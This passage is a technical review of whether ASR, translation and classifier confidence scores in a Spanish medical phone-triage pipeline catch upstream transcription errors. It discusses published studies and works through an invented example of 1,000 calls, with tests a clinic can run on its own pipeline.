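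Between −5 and 5 dB, however, the correction made calibration worse, and in the lower half of that range it doubled the ECE. The paper calls this mild, but it matters for a phone line, where a call from a noisy street is more likely to be near 0 dB than −15 dB. The correction also did little for discrimination, so a gate that depends on ranking would gain very little. The study measured discrimination by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of wrong tokens that pass equals the share of right tokens that fail. In heavy noise it fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%, and it was already about 25% in the lightest noise.

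Training a separate scorer improves the ranking much more. In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) copied Whisper and replaced the copy's last layer, which normally scores every token in the vocabulary, with one that outputs a single number. The copy receives the audio and a finished transcript and gives each word a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained it on about 1,700 hours of English speech, with each transcribed word marked right or wrong.

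On nine test sets, Whisper's own probabilities had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.86, and the large version of the new scorer had 0.77 to 0.94. One of the largest gains was on recordings of dinner-party conversation, from 0.69 to 0.90. The scorer also helped in languages left out of its confidence training: AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.90 for French, from 0.73 to 0.85 for Italian and from 0.79 to 0.86 for Portuguese. These results make the large version a reasonable candidate for the phone line, although Spanish wasn't among the test languages. The small version is riskier because it did worse than Whisper's raw probabilities on Italian and Portuguese.

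AUROC can overstate how useful a confidence score is when errors are rare. On clean audiobooks, where Whisper got 2.6% of words wrong, its own probabilities had an AUROC of 0.78, but on average across thresholds, only about one flagged word in five was wrong. With the large scorer, it was nearly two in three. Aggarwal and colleagues also applied this scorer to another company's recogniser without retraining it, and it beat that recogniser's own confidence scores (0.94 against 0.86). A clinic could therefore add such a scorer to a commercial ASR service, but it would have to run a second large model on every call, and the scorer would still not detect missing words.

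#### Text invented from noise

Speech recognisers sometimes produce fluent text when nobody has spoken. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 clips of machine hum, wind and other sounds, some with speech too faint to transcribe. The correct output was an empty transcript. Four recent recognisers produced text for 25% to 36% of the clips, while the paper's own model, built to recognise whispered speech, did so for 4.5%. That model learns to predict the pitch of the voice. When a prediction is poor, it treats that part of the audio as unreliable and gives it less weight.

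The test counted only whether text appeared, so it doesn't show whether a confidence score would have caught that text. For Whisper, it mostly would not. Whisper has a built-in filter that discards a segment when the model's estimated probability of speech and its average token probability are both low. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) tested the filter on about 27,000 non-speech clips. It let through 73% of the clips with the small model and 87% with the large one, often because the invented text had high confidence.

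Aparin and colleagues also found that simple linear classifiers using only the activity inside Whisper's audio encoder could separate the clips that passed from those that didn't. Adjusting that activity cut the rates to 14% and 27%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. So the model contains usable information about whether anyone is speaking, but its output probabilities reflect little of it.

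A cruder defence is to compare each transcript with a list of phrases Whisper is known to invent. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that 1,270 repeated outputs made up 67% of all the text Whisper invented. The phone line could also use a separate speech detector to escalate recordings without clear speech. Otherwise, when a patient is gasping and can't speak, the classifier would receive a sentence of invented text.

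### Whether the stage's errors reach the final output

Even a score that found every ASR error would have limited use if most of those errors were harmless. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) asked two clinicians to compare what patients had said with a speech recogniser's transcripts. The 298 utterances came from follow-up calls after cataract surgery and from mock consultations with a family doctor. Every transcript contained an error, and the average word error rate (WER) was 51%. The clinicians judged that in most cases the errors didn't change their understanding of the patient's condition. For 20 utterances, the only differences were non-lexical sounds such as "um".

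A harmful transcription error can be as small as writing "isn't" for "is" in a sentence about extra bleeding. None of the standard transcript measures that Ellis and colleagues tried reliably separated harmless errors from dangerous ones. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a tuned prompt did much better, and its labels matched the clinicians' final labels in 45 of 50 test cases. The clinicians had initially agreed on only 79% of cases, so some judgements are a matter of opinion. A clinic could use such a model to sort errors before a nurse checks them, but the clinic would still have to run the chain to see which errors change its label.

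Counting errors only in medical terms is a simpler way to give more weight to important words. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) does this with a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. On the phone line, this measure would count the lost "warfarina" but not the lost "no", because negations aren't medical terms. It also needs a correct transcript for comparison. A live gate that checked confidence only on the medical terms in the ASR output would miss the warfarin error, because the output contains "harina" (flour), which isn't a medical term.

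The type of error matters too. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *PiDA*, using a neural Vietnamese-to-English chain. For about 3,000 sentences, they translated the correct transcript and the output of two speech recognisers, and recorded how many more edits the translations of the recognisers' output needed to match the reference. They then fitted a regression to estimate how much each type of recognition error adds to the editing needed, allowing for differences between sentences and recognisers.

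| ASR error, at one per ten words | Added edits per 100 words |
|---|---|
| Deleted word | 13.4 |
| Inserted word | 12.8 |
| Wrong vowel | 9.8 |
| Wrong tone | 7.9 |
| Wrong consonant | 7.2 |
| Foreign term written as Vietnamese syllables | 5.9 |
| Word that sounds unrelated | 2.3 (not statistically significant) |

Deletions did the most damage, and they are the errors that word confidence can't flag. Some of this effect is mechanical, because a word missing from the transcript is often missing from the translation too, and the measure counts that as an edit. But the result fits the breathing call, where the only error was one missing word. A clinic could easily run the same regression, replacing the edit count with whether the label changed, to learn which kinds of ASR error it should worry about.

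How much ASR errors matter also depends on what the chain does with the text. *PARSA-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for Persian audio models, compared transcription errors with final answers item by item. Answers got steadily worse as transcripts got worse on tasks where the answer had to preserve the content of the speech, but transcript quality had little effect on multiple-choice reasoning.

The most relevant result for the phone line comes from a chain that also ends in a classifier. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) sorted spoken news stories into topics with a speech model and with a matching chain of ASR and language model. When both got the topic wrong, the transcript was correct in 81% of cases. These were classification errors, such as putting a story about a technology company under business. ASR confidence can't reveal them because the ASR made no error.

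The same limit applies to the phone line. In the nurse's sample of 1,000 calls, 80 transcripts and 77 labels were wrong. If 27 of the 42 inherited errors began in the transcript and the other 15 in the translation, the remaining 50 wrong labels came from calls with correct transcripts. A perfect ASR score would be 0 for every wrong transcript and 1 for every correct one, giving an AUROC of 1 for transcript errors. But a gate that escalated all 80 calls with a score of 0 would catch only 27 of the 77 wrong labels (35%), and the score's AUROC for wrong labels would be 0.65.

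### The 2016 experiment that measured both

Le, Lecouteux and Besacier (2016), in *Automatic Quality Assessment for Speech Translation Using Joint ASR and MT Features*, tested how well a recogniser's word confidence scores predicted errors, first in the transcript and then in the translation. Their systems are long out of date, but their test design is still the best one for builders to follow.

Three speakers read each of 2,231 French news sentences aloud, which gave 6,693 recordings lasting almost 17 hours. Each recording had an ASR output, a correct transcript, machine translations of both, and a corrected English translation. Two recognisers, with WERs of 17.4% and 12.5% on the test set, produced the ASR output, and one statistical MT system produced the machine translations. Each word of a translation was labelled good if it matched the corrected version exactly, by its stem or as a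 synonym, and bad otherwise. Words missing from the translation didn't count.

When the MT system translated correct transcripts, 18.4% of the words were bad. With ASR output, the share rose to 38.9% for the weaker recogniser and 37.2% for the stronger one. This increase exaggerates the effect of ASR errors because the references were made by editing the machine's translation of the correct transcript. Editors would have left acceptable phrases alone, so that translation gets credit for its own wording. A translation of the ASR output could be just as good but lose points for using different words.

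Le and colleagues acknowledge that reusing these references is a strong assumption. They argue that translation quality didn't differ hugely between the two conditions, but BLEU fell from 57.9 to 30.9 and 33.1. Between the two recognisers, a 4.9-point drop in WER reduced the share of bad words by only 1.7 points. If that trend were linear down to a perfect transcript, about 33% of words would still be bad, far more than the 18.4% they measured. Two recognisers are little evidence, but a large part of the rise in bad words probably comes from the references, or from differences in formatting between ASR output and written text.

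They then trained models to predict which words were bad. The nine ASR features included each transcribed word's confidence, duration, part of speech and language model probability. To apply these to the translation, they matched each English word to the French word it came from. The 24 types of MT feature included the MT system's own word probabilities and whether Google and Bing used the same word. Each result is the average of the F-measures for good and bad words.

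| What the model predicts | Features | Weaker recogniser | Stronger recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong words in the transcript | ASR | 68.7% | 59.8% |
| Bad words in the translation | ASR | 49.7% | 44.6% |
| Bad words in the translation | MT | 60.6% | 59.8% |
| Bad words in the translation | ASR and MT models, equal weight | 53.0% | 48.5% |
| Bad words in the translation | ASR and MT features in one model | 60.3% | 59.2% |

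The ASR features predicted errors fairly well in the transcript, but in the translation they did no better than labelling words at random in the right proportions, which would score 50% on this measure. Combining the ASR and MT models with equal weight was worse than using the MT model alone. Training one model on all the features avoided most of that loss but still did not beat the MT model.

Le and colleagues say that these figures all use a decision threshold of 0.5, and that the ASR and MT models respond very differently to changes in the threshold. When they raised it, so that the models flagged more words, the combinations did better than MT features alone. At 0.75, with the weaker recogniser, all three approaches had an F-measure of 60% for bad words. For good words, MT features alone reached 61%, the single model with all the features 66%, and the equal-weight combination 68%. A gate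 using either combination would therefore make fewer needless escalations while finding errors about as well.

The reply is plausible, because a score of 44.6%, below the level of guessing, suggests a badly placed threshold more than a useless ranking. But they found and measured the advantage at 0.75 on the same data, and they say they lacked the data to tune a threshold properly. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that ASR features add something to MT features, but a simple average with an untuned threshold can lose that benefit. The confidence score itself may not be the useful part. When they removed features one by one, the recogniser's word confidence ranked 29th of 33 for the weaker recogniser and 10th for the stronger one, while language-model and part-of-speech features ranked higher on average.

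No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated this experiment with neural systems. Macháček, Züfle and Klejch (2026) come closest in *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors*. They write that there is still no established way to evaluate confidence in speech translation. They had people mark the errors in 329 translated segments from current systems. About half of the errors lined up with a mistake in the transcript, and the other half with correct text. They then tested quality estimators, most of which use an ASR transcript, but didn't test ASR confidence.

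If their split holds elsewhere, a perfect ASR confidence score could flag at most about half of the errors in a modern speech translation. It is unknown how close real scores come to that limit. The 2016 figures can't be used to estimate this, because neural recognisers compute confidence differently and neural MT systems can turn a faulty transcript into fluent English. Anyone building a gate has to measure how well the score predicts final errors on their own chain.

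### Running both tests on your own chain

The tests need the set of calls described earlier, each with a correct transcript, translation and label. The steps below are for the ASR score.

1. Turn the word scores into one score per call, such as the lowest or the average. If several versions seem promising, choose between them on one half of the calls and run the tests on the other half.
2. Mark each transcript right or wrong, and calculate the score's AUROC for wrong transcripts. Repeat this for noisy calls and for each group of speakers the clinic serves. Count deletions and recordings without speech separately, since the score is likely to miss both.
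3. For each call with a wrong transcript and a wrong label, use oracle substitution to check whether the ASR error caused the wrong label.
4. Calculate the share of all wrong labels that come from calls with a wrong transcript. This is the most that a gate could catch by escalating every wrong transcript and nothing else.
5. Calculate the score's AUROC for wrong labels. Then pick the number of calls the nurses could review, flag that many with the lowest scores, and count the wrong labels among them.

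The MT system's translation counts as correct if it is faithful to the transcript the system received, even if that transcript is wrong. Step 3 substitutes the correct translation only if the label stays wrong with the correct transcript. The second test is trivial for the classifier because its output is the final output.

Suppose the clinic uses the lowest word score and can review 200 of the 1,000 calls. The counts might look like this:

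| Transcript | Label | Calls | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 27 | 15 | 56% |
| Wrong | Right | 53 | 41 | 77% |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | 8 | 16% |
| Right | Right | 870 | 136 | 16% |

The confidence score predicts wrong transcripts much better than wrong labels. The 200 calls it flags, a fifth of the total, include 56 of the 80 wrong transcripts (70%) but only 23 of the 77 wrong labels (30%). If the nurses reviewed 200 calls picked at random, they would find about 15 of the wrong labels, so the score would help them correct only about eight more.

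This is because most of the wrong labels come from calls with correct transcripts, where the score is no better than chance. The score also flags harmful ASR errors less often than harmless ones, as expected if many of the harmful errors are missing words. But the first row has only 27 calls, so its 56% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way, and the clinic would need a larger sample to be sure of that difference.

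The remedy depends on which test the score fails. If it misses many wrong transcripts, a trained scorer like the one from Aggarwal and colleagues may help, along with a separate check for missing speech. If it finds them but few of them affect the label, a better ASR score will hardly improve the gate, so the clinic should look for a score that responds to errors in the translation and the label, or train a model to combine the stage scores. Before choosing a remedy, it should count how many of the 23 wrong labels the existing gate already escalates, because an ASR score helps only where the classifier was confident and wrong.

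## Checking whether a score at the end of the chain reveals earlier errors

The phone line's gate uses the classifier's confidence, which is the probability that the label fits the English text. The clinic needs to know how likely the label is to fit what the patient said. Every earlier error has to pass through the classifier before it can change the label, but the confidence doesn't necessarily drop when an earlier stage fails, because the classifier receives only the English text.

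### The probability the clinic needs

As before, a is the recording, w a transcript and y a label. To keep the example small, assume that the MT system translates every transcript correctly, so the classifier's confidence depends only on w. The ASR system passes on its best transcript, ŵ, and the chain reports p(y | ŵ). The clinic needs p(y | a). Because the patient's exact words are uncertain, this is an average over all possible transcripts, weighted by how probable each one is given the recording:

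p(y | a) = Σ_w p(w | a) × p(y | w)

The formula assumes that the label depends only on the words in the recording. That isn't quite true of a medical phone line, where gasping is also a sign of urgency, but it is close enough here.

Suppose that in the breathing call the ASR system gives "Puedo respirar bien" a probability of 0.6 and "No puedo respirar bien" a probability of 0.4. The label "routine" has a probability of 0.97 under the first transcript and 0.05 under the second. Then:

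p(routine | a) = 0.6 × 0.97 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.602

The chain reports 0.97, and the gate accepts the call. The right figure is 0.60, far below the threshold of 0.90.

Better calibration of the classifier on correct text would not help. It may already be perfect, with 97 of every 100 labels at 0.97 fitting the text. The chain lost the other 0.37 when the ASR system passed on a single transcript and discarded its doubt about the alternative. In general, the chain overstates the probability by:

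p(y | ŵ) − p(y | a) = (1 − p(ŵ | a)) × (p(y | ŵ) − p̄)

Here p̄ is the label's average probability under the other transcripts, weighted by how likely they are. In the breathing call, the gap is 0.4 × (0.97 − 0.05) = 0.368. The gap is close to zero if the ASR system gives its transcript a probability near 1, or if the other transcripts lead to the same label. For example, uncertainty about whether a patient said "eh" or "y" before reporting an overdose makes no difference, because the call is urgent either way.

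The gap can also be negative. If "urgent" has a probability of 0.70 under the best transcript and 0.95 under the alternative, the same weights give 0.80, so the chain's score of 0.70 is too low. Scores that are too high are the main problem for a gate that accepts only scores of 0.90 or more, because an accepted score can be at most 0.10 too low but can be too high by almost its whole value.

A real chain also has to allow for doubt about the translation, which adds a second sum:

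p(y | a) = Σ_w Σ_e p(w | a) × p(e | w) × p(y | e)

Splitting probability between equally good translations does no harm here. "I will begin" and "I will start" lead to the same label, so their probabilities add up for that label.

A chain can estimate these sums by sampling several transcripts and running each through the later stages, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the ASR system's probabilities. If the system had given "No puedo respirar bien" a probability of only 0.02, the sum would be 0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.952, and the gate would still accept the call. Recognisers that become overconfident in heavy noise, as Whisper does, will produce cases like this.

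### What the gate catches on the 1,000 calls

In the nurse's sample of 1,000 calls, 77 labels were wrong: 42 inherited errors and 35 local ones. The gate escalates 150 of the calls, as follows:

| English text | Label | Calls | Escalated | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right | 839 | 82 | 757 |
| Correct | Wrong (local error) | 35 | 28 | 7 |
| Faulty | Right | 84 | 33 | 51 |
| Faulty | Wrong (inherited error) | 42 | 7 | 35 |
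| All | | 1,000 | 150 | 850 |

The gate catches 28 of the classifier's own 35 mistakes (80%), but only 7 of the 42 inherited errors (17%). It escalates 15% of all calls, and escalating that many at random would have caught about six inherited errors, so the classifier's confidence is almost useless for detecting them.

The classifier's confidence does respond to faulty text. The gate escalates 32% of the calls with a faulty translation and 13% of those with a correct one. But most of these extra escalations are calls whose label was right anyway. Garbled text lowers the classifier's confidence, though "routine" is often still the right answer. A text that has lost "no" or turned warfarin into flour reads like an ordinary message, and the classifier labels it with ordinary confidence. An evaluator who checked only whether confidence drops on faulty text would not notice that the gate mainly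 detects harmless upstream errors.

If the clinic tests its gate only on correct English text, the gate accepts 764 calls, of which 7 (0.9%) have a wrong label. In use, it accepts 850 calls, of which 42 (4.9%) have a wrong label, when the clinic would expect about 8 based on the test. The nurses would not notice the extra errors from their workload, because the gate accepts a similar share of calls in the test (87%) and in use (85%).

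If the 35 accepted inherited errors have about the same scores as the accepted correct labels, raising the threshold enough to catch half of them would mean escalating about half of the 850 accepted calls. A score that caught inherited errors as reliably as the present one catches local errors would stop about 34 of the 42 inherited errors, leaving about 15 wrong labels among 823 accepted calls, or 1.8%.

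### Scoring the translation against a transcript

The counts in the phone line example are invented. The closest real measurements test quality estimation (QE) models, which score translations rather than labels. When the source is speech, a text-based QE model needs a transcript, which in practice comes from an automatic speech recognition (ASR) system.

In 2024, Han and colleagues measured this effect. They ran seven direct speech translation models of very different quality on recordings in Spanish and English. To get quality labels, they scored each translation with xCOMET and MetricX, which compare a translation with a human reference. They then ran xCOMET without the reference, as a QE model, giving it either the correct transcript or one from Whisper. In a separate test, they gave CometKiwi transcripts from a commercial recogniser and compared its scores with human ratings of 4,160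 German translations of technical talks. The table gives the rank correlations with the labels, including those for the best estimator they built to take the audio directly.

| Test | Text-based, correct transcript | Text-based, ASR transcript | Audio-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish to English, xCOMET labels | 0.929 | 0.892 | 0.895 |
| Spanish to English, MetricX labels | 0.812 | 0.782 | 0.834 |
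| English to German, xCOMET labels | 0.967 | 0.910 | 0.925 |
| English to German, human ratings | 0.580 | 0.486 | 0.509 |

The two rows with xCOMET labels overstate how well the estimates work, because the same model supplied both the estimate and the label. Ranking is also easier because the translation models vary widely in quality, with the Spanish-to-English models ranging from 7.81 to 39.53 BLEU. A gate has to find the bad outputs of a single system, which is harder. The human ratings are the best guide, and CometKiwi kept 84% of its correlation with them when it had to rely on ASR transcripts.

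The loss was nearly the same in the test by Züfle and colleagues described earlier, which used 5,560 rated translations of conference talks. With Whisper's transcripts, CometKiwi kept 83% of its average agreement with human ratings. Its ability to rank whole translation systems hardly changed, falling from 87.7 to 87.0 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Errors in single transcripts average out over thousands of segments, but this doesn't help a gate, which decides one call at a time.

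These results give fair support to transcript-based scores, which keep most of their usefulness even with roughly one word error in every four words. But a score can fail on the calls that matter most while its overall correlation with quality falls only modestly. On the phone line, only 8% of calls have wrong transcripts, but they contain 27 of the 77 wrong labels. A score could be useless on all of those calls and still correlate well with quality overall.

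The measure Züfle and colleagues used also differs from a gate's task. For each segment, they compared the estimator's ranking of four systems' translations with the human raters' ranking, then averaged over segments. This tests whether an estimator can pick the best translation of one sentence, whereas a gate has to compare different calls with one another. An estimator could be good at one task and poor at the other.

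### When the estimator and the translator share a transcript

Han and colleagues show how a transcript-based score can fail. A Spanish recording says that Carpanedo took part in two individual races at the championship ("campeonato"). The translation gives the name as "Calpaniado" and calls the championship a "camp". The transcript supplied to the estimator contains the same two mistakes, with "campamento" in place of "campeonato". The translation is nearly perfect when judged against that transcript, and the estimator gave it 0.932. The quality label, an xCOMET score computed with the correct transcript and a human reference, was 0.611. The audio-based estimator gave the translation 0.497.

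In this example, a large Whisper model translated the audio directly, and a separate, medium-sized Whisper model transcribed it for the estimator. The two happened to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they belong to the same family. But in a chain like the phone line, an estimator that uses the chain's own transcript receives every ASR error that the MT system received.

The breathing call shows why this matters. Suppose that a good QE model scores the English text, and that each transcript either includes "no" or omits it:

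| Transcript given to the MT system | English text | Transcript given to the estimator | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits "no" | "I can breathe well" | Omits "no" | High score for a wrong translation |
| Omits "no" | "I can breathe well" | Includes "no" | Low score for a wrong translation |
| Includes "no" | "I can't breathe well" | Omits "no" | Low score for a correct translation |

When the translation and its score are based on the same transcript, an ASR error can only lead to the result in the top row, which is the one that gets past a gate. Separate recognisers make the other two results possible: a useful warning and a needless escalation. In Han and colleagues' tests with xCOMET, every translation came from a direct model and the transcript from a separate run, so part of the fall in correlation reflects correct translations that looked wrong. Their figures therefore don't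 show how much a shared transcript would hide.

Cettolo, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics*, come closer to measuring this. They studied scoring models that compare a translation with both its source and a human reference, and asked what happens when an ASR transcript replaces the human one. Their main tests cover 79 language pairs and six translation systems, three of them cascades. For each pairing, they correlated the scores based on ASR transcripts with the scores based on human transcripts. These are the results for MetricX on English TED talks translated into 14 languages:

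| Cascade being scored | Whisper transcripts (WER 7.0%) | OWSM transcripts (WER 9.4%) | SeamlessM4T transcripts (WER 18.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, then MT | 0.947 (own) | 0.953 | 0.921 |
| OWSM, then MT | 0.971 | 0.927 (own) | 0.938 |
| SeamlessM4T, then MT | 0.972 | 0.963 | 0.931 (own) |

More accurate transcripts give better agreement when they come from a different recogniser than the cascade's, but this does not hold for a cascade's own transcripts. For the OWSM cascade, OWSM's transcripts gave worse agreement than SeamlessM4T's, even though SeamlessM4T's had about twice as many word errors. Cettolo and colleagues suggest that the shared transcript inflates the scores, because the comparison then tests only the MT system. They left these cases out of their later totals.

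The differences are only a few hundredths, but MetricX also used a human reference translation, which reveals many errors regardless of the transcript. When Cettolo and colleagues removed the source, MetricX's scores on the TED talks still had a correlation of 0.94 with its normal scores. A live gate has no reference, so nothing else in its inputs would reveal a mistake shared by the transcript and translation. The bias is probably larger there, though nobody seems to have measured it.

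A clinic that wants to use a text-based estimator should therefore give it a transcript from a second recogniser, preferably one from an unrelated family. This requires another ASR run per call and will cause some false alarms. How many depends on the second recogniser's accuracy. Cettolo and colleagues tested an extreme case in Bemba, a language spoken in Zambia, with a recogniser that got 73% of words wrong, mostly by splitting them in the wrong places. On MetricX's scale from 0 (best) to 25 (worst), the average scores of three translation systems went from about 8 with human transcripts to about 13.5 with the recogniser's transcripts. Randomly mismatched human transcripts gave about 10.4. A gate using the poor transcripts would have escalated many good translations.

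#### What the 20% limit means

Cettolo and colleagues recommend ASR transcripts over back-translations when the WER is at most 20%. In back-translation, an MT system translates the human reference back into the source language to replace the missing transcript. Because the 20% limit comes from comparing these two substitutes, it doesn't establish the WER up to which a gate can trust a transcript-based score. At or below 20% WER, ASR transcripts gave the better agreement in 87.4% of comparisons. Above 20%, back-translations did so in 85.5%. With automatic segmentation of the audio, which is closer to real use, the figure for ASR transcripts at or below the limit fell to 74.7%.

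Back-translation requires a reference translation, so a gate can't use it. The limit also doesn't apply directly to the phone line. A WER of 10% would not protect the clinic if the errors fell on negations and drug names.

In the same study, MetricX's scores for 304 translations correlated slightly better with human ratings when it used Whisper's transcripts (0.586) than when it used human transcripts (0.567). Cettolo and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small, and their recordings were clean, with one speaker at a time. Still, if a recogniser is accurate and independent of the chain, its mistakes may reduce an estimator's accuracy very little on average.

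### Estimators that take the audio

An estimator that takes the recording directly doesn't depend on a transcript, so in principle it could notice the missing "no". Progress has been real but modest. The International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT) ran a shared task on this in 2026. According to IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, entrants had to predict human ratings of translations from English into German and Chinese, using the recording, a transcript or both. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier report the organisers' results for their entry, HydraQE, and for the task's baselines:

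| Estimator | Source it uses | Average rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| HydraQE | Audio | 0.291 |
| CometKiwi | Transcript | 0.285 |
| SpeechQE (Han and colleagues) | Audio | 0.227 |
| BLASER 2.0 | Audio | 0.194 |

HydraQE's lead over CometKiwi is smaller than the spread among its own three output layers (trained on human ratings, MetricX scores and xCOMET scores), which separately scored between 0.286 and 0.298. It is also unclear whether CometKiwi used human or machine transcripts. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier describe them as human-made, which would make HydraQE's result impressive, but IWSLT's task page lists CometKiwi as an "ASR-based" baseline. If the transcripts came from a speech recogniser, HydraQE only matched a baseline that was given faulty input.

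HydraQE's training also leaves out the errors a clinic should fear most, small changes in wording that reverse the meaning. To teach it what bad translations look like, Krahn and Fosler-Lussier damaged good ones, for instance by cutting 30% to 60% of the words or substituting an unrelated sentence. They avoided small changes because altering one or two words can reverse the meaning or hardly matter, and they had no automatic way to tell which. They also intended the damaged examples to keep HydraQE from scoring poor translations too high, but its scores still clustered near the top of the scale.

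#### Whether they use the recording at all

An estimator can take audio as input without using it. Poor translations are often clumsy, so a model can predict human ratings fairly well from the translation alone. Züfle and colleagues tested for this by pairing each translation with a randomly chosen source from the same data. If an estimator depends on the source, its agreement with human ratings should fall sharply under this random pairing. SpeechCOMET, in the table below, is a family of estimators they trained by replacing the text input of a CometKiwi-style model with audio.

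| Estimator | Source it uses | Agreement with the right source | Agreement with a random source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | Human transcript | 0.346 | 0.097 |
| SpeechQE | Audio | 0.298 | 0.073 |
| BLASER 2.0 | Audio | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| SpeechCOMET with SONAR audio encoder | Audio | 0.201 | 0.170 |
| SpeechCOMET with Whisper audio encoder | Audio | 0.178 | 0.154 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, fine-tuned | Audio | 0.401 | 0.146 |

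The two SpeechCOMET models lost almost nothing, so they mostly scored the English-to-German or English-to-Chinese output without regard to what the speaker had said. In a gate, they would give "I can breathe well" about the same score whatever the patient had said. SpeechQE, BLASER 2.0 and Qwen2.5-Omni, a general language model that accepts audio, did depend on the recording. When Züfle and colleagues gave SpeechCOMET both audio and text, it relied on the text. Shuffling the transcripts hurt its performance badly, while shuffling the recordings had a negligible effect.

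The problem also occurs outside audio. Cettolo and colleagues shuffled the source transcripts given to COMET, a widely used scoring model whose inputs also include a reference, and found that its scores stayed nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.98 between the original and new scores. A builder therefore can't tell which inputs affect an estimator's score just by looking at a list of them.

Even an estimator whose score depends on the recording can miss some differences in it. Züfle and colleagues tested estimators on pairs of translations in which only the speaker's voice shows which one is right. In some pairs the voice indicates the speaker's gender, which changes word endings in French, Spanish and Italian. In others it conveys stress, intonation, a pause, emotion or politeness. None of the estimators reliably preferred the right translation. This could matter to the clinic, because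 "Tomo dos pastillas" can be a statement ("I take two pills") or a question ("Do I take two pills?"), depending on intonation.

Züfle and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal activity of the Whisper-based SpeechCOMET and of Qwen2.5-Omni, and could recover both the speaker's gender and whether the sentence was a question. Both estimators therefore had this information but did not use it in their scores, probably because few of their training examples had ratings that depended on it. Training examples built around such differences might fix this, but more audio of the same kind would not.

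For now, the best results come from using the transcript and the recording together. With Whisper's transcripts, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni reached an agreement of 0.453 from both, compared with 0.433 from the transcript alone and 0.401 from the audio alone. Transcripts also did well in Han and colleagues' test of marking the exact words that are wrong, where a text-based model with a good recogniser had an F1 of 0.485 and their audio-based model, which they had not trained for this task, had 0.467. But these averages don't show whether adding the audio changes the score on a particular call whose transcript has lost a word, which is the important question for a chain.

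#### Two tests for the phone line

A clinic can adapt both of Züfle and colleagues' tests to its own recordings without human quality ratings. The test calls should have correct English translations, which the nurse's sample already includes.

1. Score each correct translation against its own recording and against a randomly chosen recording from another call. If the two scores are usually close, the estimator is ignoring the audio and can't reveal ASR errors.
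2. Have the nurse copy each translation and make one change that alters its medical meaning, such as removing "not", swapping a drug name or changing a dose. Score both versions against the recording, and count how often the correct version gets the higher score, with ties as failures. An estimator that guesses without ties will score about 50%.

The changed versions should read as naturally as the originals, or the estimator could pass the test just by detecting awkward English. The results should also be reported by type of change, since an estimator might detect a wrong drug name but miss a lost negation.

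An estimator that passes both tests still scores the translation, not the label, so the clinic would use it alongside the classifier's confidence. The last check is to run it on the 850 calls that the present gate accepts and count how many of the 35 inherited errors among them it ranks as most doubtful. If the clinic can escalate another 85 of these calls, choosing them at random would catch three or four of the errors, and the estimator would have to catch many more to be worth adding.

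## Passing uncertainty from one stage to the next

In the breathing call, the ASR system gave the correct transcript a probability of 0.4 but passed on only the incorrect one, so the classifier reported 0.97 when the right figure was 0.60. An estimator at the end of the chain has to work out that uncertainty from the recording, even though the ASR system had already computed it. A builder can instead keep the information in the chain by passing on several candidates, running the whole chain many times and counting how often the runs agree, giving the next model the uncertainty as an input, or sending each stage's score straight to the gate.

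### Passing on several candidates

Beam search already produces a ranked list of transcripts, and an ordinary chain discards all but the first. The clinic could use the list as follows:

1. Keep the five best transcripts and their probabilities.
2. Rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1.
3. Translate and classify each transcript separately.
4. Average the five probabilities of "urgent", using the rescaled probabilities as weights.

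This uses only five terms to approximate the sum over all possible transcripts. Rescaling assumes that the list contains the correct transcript, or at least one that leads to the same label.

The MT model can also merge the candidates into one translation. Min, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *When End-to-End is Overkill*, translating English speech into Chinese text. They aligned the five best transcripts word by word, filling gaps with placeholders. The MT model then processed all five and averaged its internal results before choosing each word. Translation models learn from far more text than recognisers do, so they are better at identifying which candidate makes sense. In one recording, the recogniser's first choice was "immutable distributed lecture", while a lower-ranked candidate had the correct word, "ledger".

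The lists contained useful information, because when Min and colleagues translated the five candidates separately, the first one gave the best translation for only 45% of sentences. But merging the candidates improved translation only a little. The ordinary cascade scored 36.8 BLEU, and adding the other candidates without aligning them raised this to 36.9. With alignment and one round of extra training, the score was 37.3, compared with 40.2 for translation from correct text. Adding features taken from the audio made the system comparable to a direct model that scored 38.0.

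Merging has a drawback for a gate because the classifier again receives a single English text, so its confidence doesn't reflect any disagreement among the transcripts. A clinic that wants a better confidence score as well as a better translation should classify the candidates separately.

### Sampling whole runs of the chain

A candidate list covers only the first stage, but the MT system may be uncertain too. In 2006, Finkel, Manning and Ng proposed a way to handle every stage of a language-processing pipeline. They treated the pipeline as a Bayesian network, a set of variables in which each depends on earlier ones, and drew random samples through it to find the most likely final output. On the phone line, the procedure would be:

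1. Sample 20 transcripts from the ASR system, choosing each token at random according to its probability.
2. Sample one English translation of each transcript.
3. Classify each translation.
4. Take the most common label, and use its share of the 20 runs as the agreement score.

Suppose 12 of a call's 20 transcripts read "Mi hijo se desmayó" ("My son fainted") and the other 8 read "Mi hijo desayunó" ("My son had breakfast"). The classifier labels the first 12 "urgent" and the other 8 "routine". The final label is "urgent" with an agreement of 12/20 = 0.60, so a gate with a threshold of 0.90 escalates the call. The ordinary chain would have classified only "My son fainted", and its confidence of 0.95 would have passed the gate.

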